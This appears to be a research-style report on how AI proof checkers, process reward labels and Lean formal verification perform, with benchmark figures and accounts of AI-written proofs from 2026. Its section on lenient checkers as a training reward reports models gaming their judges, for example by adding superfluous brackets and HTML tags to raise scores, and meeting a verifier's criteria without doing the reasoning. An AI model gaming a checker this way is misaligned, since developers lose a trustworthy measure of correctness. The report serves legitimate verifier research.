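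### Annotators who see a model's analysis

One way to save expert time is to show annotators an AI model's analysis of the proof. Kong and colleagues did this for 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and for a larger set of about 2,000 annotations used to train a checker. Next to each proof, annotators saw model-written assessments, lists of supposed errors and predictions of the first wrong step. Their instructions were not to trust this material by default and to base the label on their own judgement.

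That instruction may not be enough. An annotator who has just read that step 4 is wrong will look hard at step 4, while one who has read three paragraphs on why the proof is correct may read it less sceptically. Annotators influenced in this way would tend to miss the same errors as the models, so a test built on their labels would overstate how good the models are.

Suppose a model finds the error in 70 of 100 flawed proofs, and an annotator working alone finds 80% of the errors, whether or not the model found them. Suppose also that after seeing the model's analysis, the annotator finds 95% of the errors it points out but only half of those it misses. The annotator then finds 66.5 + 15 = 81.5 errors, slightly more than the 80 found alone, so the analysis appears to have helped. But the model found 66.5 of those 81.5 errors, so a test based on these labels would put its detection rate at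 82% instead of the true 70%. Labels from an annotator working alone would have given the correct rate.

These percentages are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. To measure it, a project could have a second group of experts label some of the same proofs without the analyses.

The selection of proofs could introduce a similar bias. Before any expert saw the proofs, Kong's team had a model judge each one several times. The team kept plausible proofs on which the verdicts varied, and removed problems whose proofs the model consistently accepted, because those problems were probably easy. This directs expert time to doubtful cases, but it may also discard proofs with errors that the model misses every time.

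### Labels from sampled continuations

Many developers avoid human labellers altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out a method that needs only the correct final answer:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model finish it several times from there. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations.
3. Compare each final answer with the correct one.
4. For a "hard" label, pass the step if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. For a "soft" label, record the share of continuations that do.

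The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without anyone having to read them. But the method measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step. Zhang and colleagues note that this estimates future success, whereas a process label should indicate whether the step itself is correct.

In the fraction problem, a correct solution reaches the equation 5x = 6x − 14. Suppose a solution has 5x = 6x − 7 instead, because its author forgot to double the 7. This leads to x = 7 and a fraction of 7/14, which is not 2/5. A good model continuing from the wrong line may correct the error and reach 14. That continuation counts as evidence that the line is correct, and under the hard rule one such continuation is enough to label it correct.

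The opposite error occurs when a step is correct but the rest of the problem is too difficult for the model. The table shows how often a step would pass under the hard rule for some assumed success rates:

| Step | One continuation succeeds | Passes with 8 continuations | Passes with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the model often repairs it | 30% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Wrong, and the model seldom repairs it | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
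| Correct, but the rest is hard | 5% | 34% | 96% |

Sampling more continuations makes the correct step more likely to be accepted, but it also accepts almost every wrong step that the model can ever repair. A stronger model has the same drawback, because it repairs more mistakes. Requiring several continuations to succeed would reject more wrong steps, but also more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and reward models trained on the stricter labels did worse.

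*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) proposes comparing the success rate after a step with the rate at the start of the solution. If the rate falls from 80% to 30%, the step probably did some harm, even though it would usually pass the hard test. Choosing the cut-off still requires some expert-labelled steps.

Label accuracy seems to depend on the difficulty of the problems. Wang and colleagues report 86% accuracy on grade-school problems with four continuations. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found only 61% to 67% accuracy, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. The largest model did no better than the smallest, although the smallest specialised in mathematics. Continuations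 that explicitly correct a wrong step can make it pass, and when a second model removed them, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. This filtering does not address correct steps that fail.

Cheap labels can therefore train a worse reward model even when there are more of them. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on about 264,000 human-labelled samples and another on 860,000 labelled by continuations, and the first was clearly better at locating errors. The two sets contained different solutions, which may explain part of the difference. But when a language model judged the steps of the same 860,000 solutions directly, the reward model trained on its labels also beat the one trained on continuations. Keeping only the solutions on which both automatic methods agreed on where the error was left about 40% of the data.

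The method fails for proofs because the problem already states the conclusion, and almost every continuation will end with it. In the altered version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, line 3 wrongly claims that the product of the listed primes plus 1 must itself be prime. A model that continues from that line will still reach Euclid's conclusion, so the false line passes.

To make the labels meaningful, someone would have to judge whether each continuation is a valid proof. An AI grader could do this cheaply, but the labels would then be only as good as that grader, and developers want them to train a better one. Human graders would have to read about 74 proofs to label an average olympiad response, which has 9.3 steps, with eight continuations for each. At the pace of Pandit's annotators, that would take about 190 hours, compared with two and a half hours for labelling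 the steps directly.

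## Benchmark tests: how well AI systems find wrong steps

An AI checker can read a proof in minutes, for a small fraction of what an expert costs, but it is useful as a grader only if it rejects most flawed proofs and few sound ones. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI systems meet this standard by giving them proofs that experts had already graded.

### Lenient judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from ten subjects at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five AI models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows small faults of exposition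 but not a broken argument.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven AI models graded the same proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed the most, at 90.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%. These two rates are close to the experts' only because the models passed some flawed proofs and rejected some sound ones, and these mistakes partly cancel out. The table shows what the published rates imply for 100 typical proofs, of which 68 are sound and 32 flawed.

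| Judge | Sound proofs passed (of 68) | Flawed proofs passed (of 32) | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59 | 13 | 72 |

Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs, and even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%. DeepSeek-V3 passed slightly more flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro and rejected more sound ones, but someone who compared only the total pass rates would choose DeepSeek-V3.

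The bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept the usual omissions in a standard type of integral, while the models give lower scores unless every step is written out. Human graders also disagree about gaps because they differ on which steps a proof can omit.

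GPT-5.2 Pro's marks hardly changed under a stricter marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, and their correlation with the experts' marks fell from 0.69 to 0.67. But the experts had graded only under the more permissive scheme, so this does not show whether a marking scheme can bring a model's marks closer to those of experts using the same scheme.

### The verdict and the location

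A checker can correctly judge that a proof is wrong but object to the wrong step. Hard2Verify lets researchers score these two abilities separately. It contains 200 olympiad-level responses that Pandit and colleagues had experts label step by step. If a checker is right about a share *a* of the sound items and a share *b* of the flawed ones, its balanced score is 2ab/(a + b). A checker that accepts everything gets 0, and one that tosses a coin gets 50 out of 100. In the first-error task, a checker gets credit for a flawed response only if it names the step that the experts marked.

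| Checker | Is the response wrong? | Is each step wrong? | Where is the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The weakest of the 29 models accepted nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 at finding the first error in a solution on *ProcessBench*, which has easier problems. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a case analysis. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, missed both errors. Human readers also miss omitted cases, as they did for 46 years with Baker's theorem.

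GPT-5 located errors better when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected as its answer. Its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse. Longer reasoning also helped. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, perhaps because the model tends to miss the same errors each time.

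Kong and colleagues tested newer models on the 888 proofs in AdvancedMathBench, which are harder to judge than average because of how the team selected them. A second AI model compared each checker's explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched those of humans 96.7% of the time.

| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a good reason |
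|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5's balanced score was 76.0 when only the verdict had to be right and 64.9 when the explanation did too. About a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave a good reason when it rejected a flawed proof, but it accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs.

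GPT-5.5 also rejected sound proofs. In an analysis of 95 such cases, it rejected 94 because it was too strict about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation. These look more like disagreements about standards of proof than failures to follow the mathematics.

Inconsistent labels may also account for some of the shortfall in locating errors. The mathematicians in Fang and colleagues' study often disagreed about which step was the first wrong one, so an AI checker's answer that differs from one expert's may match another's.

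### Proving and checking

To find out whether checking is easier than proving, Pandit and colleagues had three models judge their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is weak evidence that AI can check proofs well, though the researchers took it as a hopeful sign. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that accepts every step is also right 60% of the time. A checker can beat that figure by rejecting just a few more wrong steps than correct ones.

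Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models proved theorems and checked proofs, using 31 doctoral-exam problems. Models that proved more of the theorems were much better at rejecting flawed proofs for a good reason, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). This fits Lakatos's view that finding a mistake takes the same kind of insight as finding a proof. But the better provers also tended to reject more sound proofs, so the correlation between theorems proved and overall checking score was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 proved the most theorems, 62%, but accepted only 53% of the sound proofs. Because the study covered only 11 models, 0.78 is the only correlation that is clearly stronger than chance would produce.

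A model that is weak at writing proofs can still be trained to check them well. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview, a model with 35 billion parameters, to check proofs using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. Before this training, the model had proved only 27% of the undergraduate problems and 17% of the doctoral ones. On 94 proofs held back from training, the trained checker accepted 79.4% of the sound proofs and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

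The trained checker read each proof eight times and accepted it only if it found no error in any reading. This raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted by two percentage points. The rule rejects a proof even if only one reading finds an error, which a majority vote would ignore. The rest of the checker's advantage over GPT-5.5 may be partly due to the labels. The same project labelled the training and test proofs, so the checker could learn which gaps the project's experts tolerated, while GPT-5.5 did not have this training.

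### Rewriting a proof in blocks

On a long proof, a checker has to keep track of definitions and assumptions over many pages. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, proposed rewriting the proof first. The new version is still in ordinary language but has some of the structure of a formal proof:

1. A language model divides the proof into blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other blocks it uses. No chain of blocks may lead back to its starting point, because the argument would then be circular.
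2. The model checks each block separately. It sees the conclusions of the other blocks that this one uses, and the premises they need, but not their proofs.
3. The model collects the objections, drops those too minor for the chosen standard, and matches the rest to places in the original text.
4. The procedure runs several times, and an objection from any run counts.

The premises matter because whether a line is correct can depend on an assumption made much earlier, as with the altered line in the proof about primes. A block puts that assumption next to the line. If the rewriting stated the assumption correctly, a checker does not have to reread the proof to find it.

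In one olympiad solution, an early block proved that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker had the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misused it, and caught the error.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, the method found about 90% of the wrong steps, the same as a plain prompt that asked the model to judge every step. Its main gain on these fairly short solutions was that it flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof as wrong.

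Rewriting is risky because a model that misunderstands a step may repair it or add a new mistake. The method includes an optional comparison with the original text. Removing this comparison made the results worse, but they were still better than those of the plain prompt.

### Treating every step as unproved

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a checker that trusts nothing until it has written out the details:

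1. The model splits the proof into steps and marks them all as open.
2. It writes a longer derivation of one open step, following the author's route to the same claim. It lists what the derivation takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside, and what is routine. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise source, and a note on why it applies.
3. If everything has support, the model marks the step as verified. If the model can point to a false statement or an invalid inference, it marks the step as flawed and then reconsiders, in case the objection is only about an unstated convention.
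4. The model accepts the proof if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives reconsideration, or if five more attempts in a row make no progress.

The rule about outside theorems is meant to catch splicing, where the author has left a cited theorem's conditions unchecked.

The test used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that collects problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed. A rejection counted as correct only if the checker also found a faulty step. The table gives averages over three trials.

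| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, strict verification | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method caught all ten flawed proofs, one more than checking one sentence at a time, and wrongly rejected one more valid proof. This detection result is encouraging, but a checker that misses a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

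The three wrong rejections involved conventions that specialists take for granted. Two concerned a matrix that the problem described only as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so dividing by the diagonal entries is not always possible, but specialists assume these entries are positive. The third concerned a property of a group, and the checker accepted that proof when it received the problem's reference solution and initial conditions.

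The First Proof problems and the experts' comments are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws or serious gaps. The study discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but the logs don't show what a model learned in training.

### Formal evidence for single steps

Another way to reduce the guesswork is to translate only the doubtful steps into Lean. This is tricky because a step can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. In the earlier proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p above 3, the fifth line argued that a number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24. If a system uses Lean to check only whether p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for these primes, the bad argument passes because the conclusion is true. To expose the error, the system has to test the rule used in the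 fifth line, which fails for 12.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tackle this as follows:

1. A model breaks the proof into small inferences and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each inference looks. It then selects the earliest suspicious one, along with a few that come just before it.
3. It writes down exactly what each selected inference has to establish. For a case analysis, for example, the cases must cover every possibility.
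4. A program checks purely numerical claims. The model translates other claims into Lean and checks whether the translation still has the same meaning. If it does, the model tries to prove the claim or its negation.
5. The system returns the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model weighs all the evidence and decides.

GPT-4o generated the test proofs, and mathematics PhD students marked the first error in each flawed proof. Of the 350 olympiad-style proofs, 197 were flawed, as were 70 of the 200 university-level proofs. Both methods in the table used GPT-5.4.

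| | Olympiad: direct prompt | Olympiad: FaithSieve | University: direct prompt | University: FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct results | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Sound proofs wrongly rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Flawed proofs wrongly accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| First error located | 133 of 197 | 146 of 197 | 42 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

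A result is fully correct if the system accepts a sound proof or locates the error in a flawed one. FaithSieve improved on the direct prompt mostly by rejecting fewer sound proofs, and partly by locating errors more accurately. It did not catch more flawed proofs. In most of its remaining mistakes, it rejected a flawed proof but placed the error at the wrong step.

The formal evidence accounts for most of the gain with GPT-5.4. Without it, the system got 73.4% of the olympiad proofs fully right, hardly better than the direct prompt. With formal evidence but a looser check on the translations, it got 70.9%, so unreliable formal evidence was worse than none. Two experts examined 135 translated statements and found 20 that had changed the meaning, 13 of which the normal check had accepted. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, most of the gain came from breaking up the proof, which raised its score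 from 53.7% to 71.1%. Formal evidence added another three points.

These scores would probably be lower on proofs by current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Pandit and colleagues found that checkers catch weaker models' errors more easily.

### Errors in research papers

A more demanding test uses First Proof's second batch of problems. Four AI systems attempted proofs, and two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt, writing reports that explained what was wrong as well as where. From the 39 attempts, Barkallah and colleagues dropped those by one system, whose proofs had too many errors, and then kept the 16 on which the referees agreed about the overall verdict. Thirteen of these were flawed and three were correct, and the reports listed 24 different errors.

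With a single run of GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched one on the referees' list. A plain prompt found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched. The block method found about three more errors, so this result alone would not settle which method is better. With further runs, the block method found 71% of the errors, but the plain prompt hardly improved.

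Authors' corrections are much easier to collect than referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues also gathered 100 papers whose authors had posted a new version with a comment such as "Lemma 4.1 has been corrected". The original versions contain 109 known errors. Even after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, each method missed roughly 40% of them, though the block method found more and raised fewer objections that matched no known error.

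A list of this kind contains only the errors that an author noticed and mentioned. Suppose a paper has one listed error and a checker raises five objections, one of which matches it. The measured precision is 20%, but if two of the other objections are also right, the true precision is 60%. Adding the missing errors to the list could only turn apparent false alarms into correct objections, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

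The referees' lists give only the location of each error. An objection to Lemma 4.1 counts as a match even if the checker's reason is wrong, which can make precision look too high. The First Proof test avoids this problem by comparing the reasons as well. Barkallah and colleagues also treat the referees' lists as complete, which lets them measure precision directly, but referees can miss errors.

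*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, introduces MathErrataBench, a larger test. It contains 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, most of them found through authors' later corrections. The issues include invalid proof steps, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, faulty algorithms, and passages that claim more than the paper proves. The test excludes typos and routine omissions.

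| Model | All issues found | Serious issues found (of 47) | Papers with every known issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, which are those that have no known repair or would take a new proof or a major loss of content to fix. It did much better than the other models, but it had some advantages in the test. It ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 ran at a medium setting. The test also did not penalise extra objections, and GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models.

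GPT-6 Astra raised 15 objections on each of 200 papers, about 3,000 in total, and matched 555 of the known issues. If a different objection matched each issue, the measured precision would be about 19%. The other 2,400 or so objections could be real issues that no author has corrected, trivial complaints or false alarms. *K2-Horizon* reports only recall because the list of known issues is incomplete. A referee using the model would still have to go through all 15 objections to a paper, and checking one can take as long as filling a gap in a proof.

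The 11 models together missed 72 issues, most of them minor. On average, they found 53% of the invalid proof steps but only 44% of the missing or violated conditions, the kind of error in the OCB2 proof. Recall on all the errors in these papers may be lower than the figures in the table, since errors that no author has noticed may be harder for models to find too.

### Lenient checkers as a training reward

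A lenient checker does more harm in training than in testing, because the model learns from whatever the checker accepts. The harm depends on how often the model's attempts are sound. The table applies two checkers' error rates to problems of different difficulty, assuming the rates don't change with difficulty.

| Share of attempts that are sound | Share of rewarded proofs that are flawed, GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench | Share of rewarded proofs that are flawed, Kong and colleagues' trained checker |
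|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 43% |
| 5% | 89% | 78% |

Both checkers still accept a sound proof much more often than a flawed one, so on average, training favours sound proofs. But if a checker almost always misses a particular kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw gets as much reward as a sound one and may be much easier to write, so the model can learn to produce such proofs more and more often. The checker's error rate on new proofs then rises above what any benchmark measured.

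Experiments on simpler tasks have produced this effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Two techniques that limit how training changes the model largely prevented this.

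That judge was very weak, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also concludes that AI judges with no special training in judging mathematics are easy to exploit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained on reasoning tasks learned to meet a verifier's criteria without doing the reasoning it was meant to test.

A flaw in a checker does not always lead to exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to try it. Of 174,760 responses from one model before training, only 19 used any of 14 known kinds of trick, too few for exploitation to take hold at that scale. But unjustified steps in proofs are not rare, since models already write plausible proofs with missing arguments, and AI checkers accept many of them.

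In the experiment on school mathematics, comparing the model's answers with an answer key showed that the judge's scores no longer matched the model's accuracy. With informal proofs, developers would notice a mismatch like this only if experts regularly read a sample of the proofs the checker had accepted.

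## Field record of 2026: AI-written proofs and computer checking

In 2026 AI models began to produce research proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

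Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours refereeing a paper. At nine hours each, the 722 manuscripts would take about 6,500 hours to referee, roughly three times the model's time on those results if each manuscript counts as one result. Including the problems it failed to solve, the model's total for all 4,000 would be 12,000 hours at three hours each. But a company can run many copies of a model at once, while only a handful of specialists can referee any given paper, and they have other work to do.

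### One sign error, three withdrawals

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

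The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This share can't be treated as an error rate, because few people could have read much of the release in a day. Counting withdrawals also overstates the number of separate mistakes when manuscripts build on one another. If five manuscripts each had a fatal error and two different manuscripts relied on each of them, five errors would lead to 15 withdrawals.

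About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority without a Lean proof. Lean rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign, so fully formalizing the proofs in the three withdrawn manuscripts would have exposed the mistake before publication.

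### Choosing what to read

Nobody could read all the manuscripts, so mathematicians had to choose which to read. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, to give readers somewhere to start.

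Referees normally use the author's record to decide how closely to read, but a single model with no public record produced all 722 manuscripts. The writing was also an inconsistent guide to quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

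Poor writing can prevent a proof from being checked. The mathematician Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a favourite problem and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a referee. Lee also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more prominent results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model's response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This response doesn't prove the result wrong, because AI checkers also reject sound proofs.

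Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The Association for Human Mathematics, which objects to this way of publishing, called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the panel did not endorse them.

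One manuscript claimed that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, a formal proof of the much stronger Riemann hypothesis confirmed the claim, but the manuscript's argument could still be wrong.

### A true lemma with a wrong proof

People prepared the manuscripts for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with help from the model that had found the results, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. In August 2026 a note pointed out a reversed condition in one of the lemmas. The lemma's printed proof was wrong, although its statement was correct.

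A made-up lemma shows how this can happen. Suppose a paper claims that x² ≤ x whenever x lies between 0 and 1, and gives this proof:

> Since x ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by x gives x² ≤ x.

The condition should be x ≤ 1. Someone who translates the proof into Lean will either notice the slip or use the right condition without noticing, and Lean will accept the result. Lean checks only the translation, so the error stays in the paper.

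According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release's ten main Lean files contain no unproved placeholders and no added axioms. This is good evidence for the ten theorems but weaker evidence for the manuscripts. Errors in the manuscripts matter because a reader who learns a method from a faulty proof may repeat the fault elsewhere, as happened in the five later papers with Baker's error.

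### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The real parts of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

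Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean, in 175,187 files, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The printed proof would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read them all.

The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. They and other mathematicians checked it in several ways:

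1. **Compilation.** A Lean file contains instructions for building a proof, and compiling the file carries them out. Every file compiled without errors, and dozens of people repeated the build. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine produced an identical proof file, byte for byte.
2. **Axioms.** Lean can list everything that a theorem assumes. The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not quietly assume the hypothesis or leave a lemma unproved.
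3. **Kernel replay.** The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks each inference. The surrounding software helps people write proofs and can run other code, which might interfere with the check. In a replay, the kernel goes through the finished proof again without that software. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) describes the same procedure for a smaller proof, in which the kernel started from an empty environment and rechecked 123,010 definitions and theorems, including the parts of Mathlib that the proof used.
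4. **Independent checkers.** Other programs read an exported copy of the proof that contains no code to run. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A third program, lean4lean, accepted all the files, although five of them first hit a computing limit that Sutherland had to raise.
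5. **Comparison of statements.** Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

On November 22 two longer checks with Lean's own kernel were still running, but that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Mathlib had its definition well before Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that produced the definition, so the people who wrote the statement were not trying to make this proof succeed.

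The certified theorems also cover a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function. *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, points out that the theorems do not cover every family of L-functions.

### A proof that nobody understands yet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge admits that he does not follow all of its arguments, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, found no errors, and has released a draft explaining the methods.

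Mathematicians want to understand the proof because they read proofs for ideas as well as for certainty. They hope its methods will help with other problems, but the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether they will.

The same newsletter describes a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still working through it. Computers confirmed a 17-million-line proof in a day, while people need months to check Masullo's, though they might learn more from it. Its readers now know that the conclusion is true, so they can no longer detect a mistake by deriving something false from that conclusion.

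The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Its prize rules require a two-year wait and general acceptance, even if a computer has checked the proof.

### Can the checker be wrong?

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The disproof did not settle the conjecture, because it passed only through bugs in the two checkers, which have since been fixed.

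A fault like this is serious because every statement follows from a contradiction. If a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1, its user can then prove any statement, true or false.

A common defence against checker bugs is to use several checkers written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. *Understanding AI* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had unnoticed bugs. But the Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail on the same file, which raises the question of how independent they are. Programs that implement the same rules from the same description could share a misunderstanding.

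As a further safeguard, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This greatly reduces the risk of an ordinary programming mistake, but someone still has to trust the definition of "incorrect" in those formal proofs and the program that checked the formal proofs.

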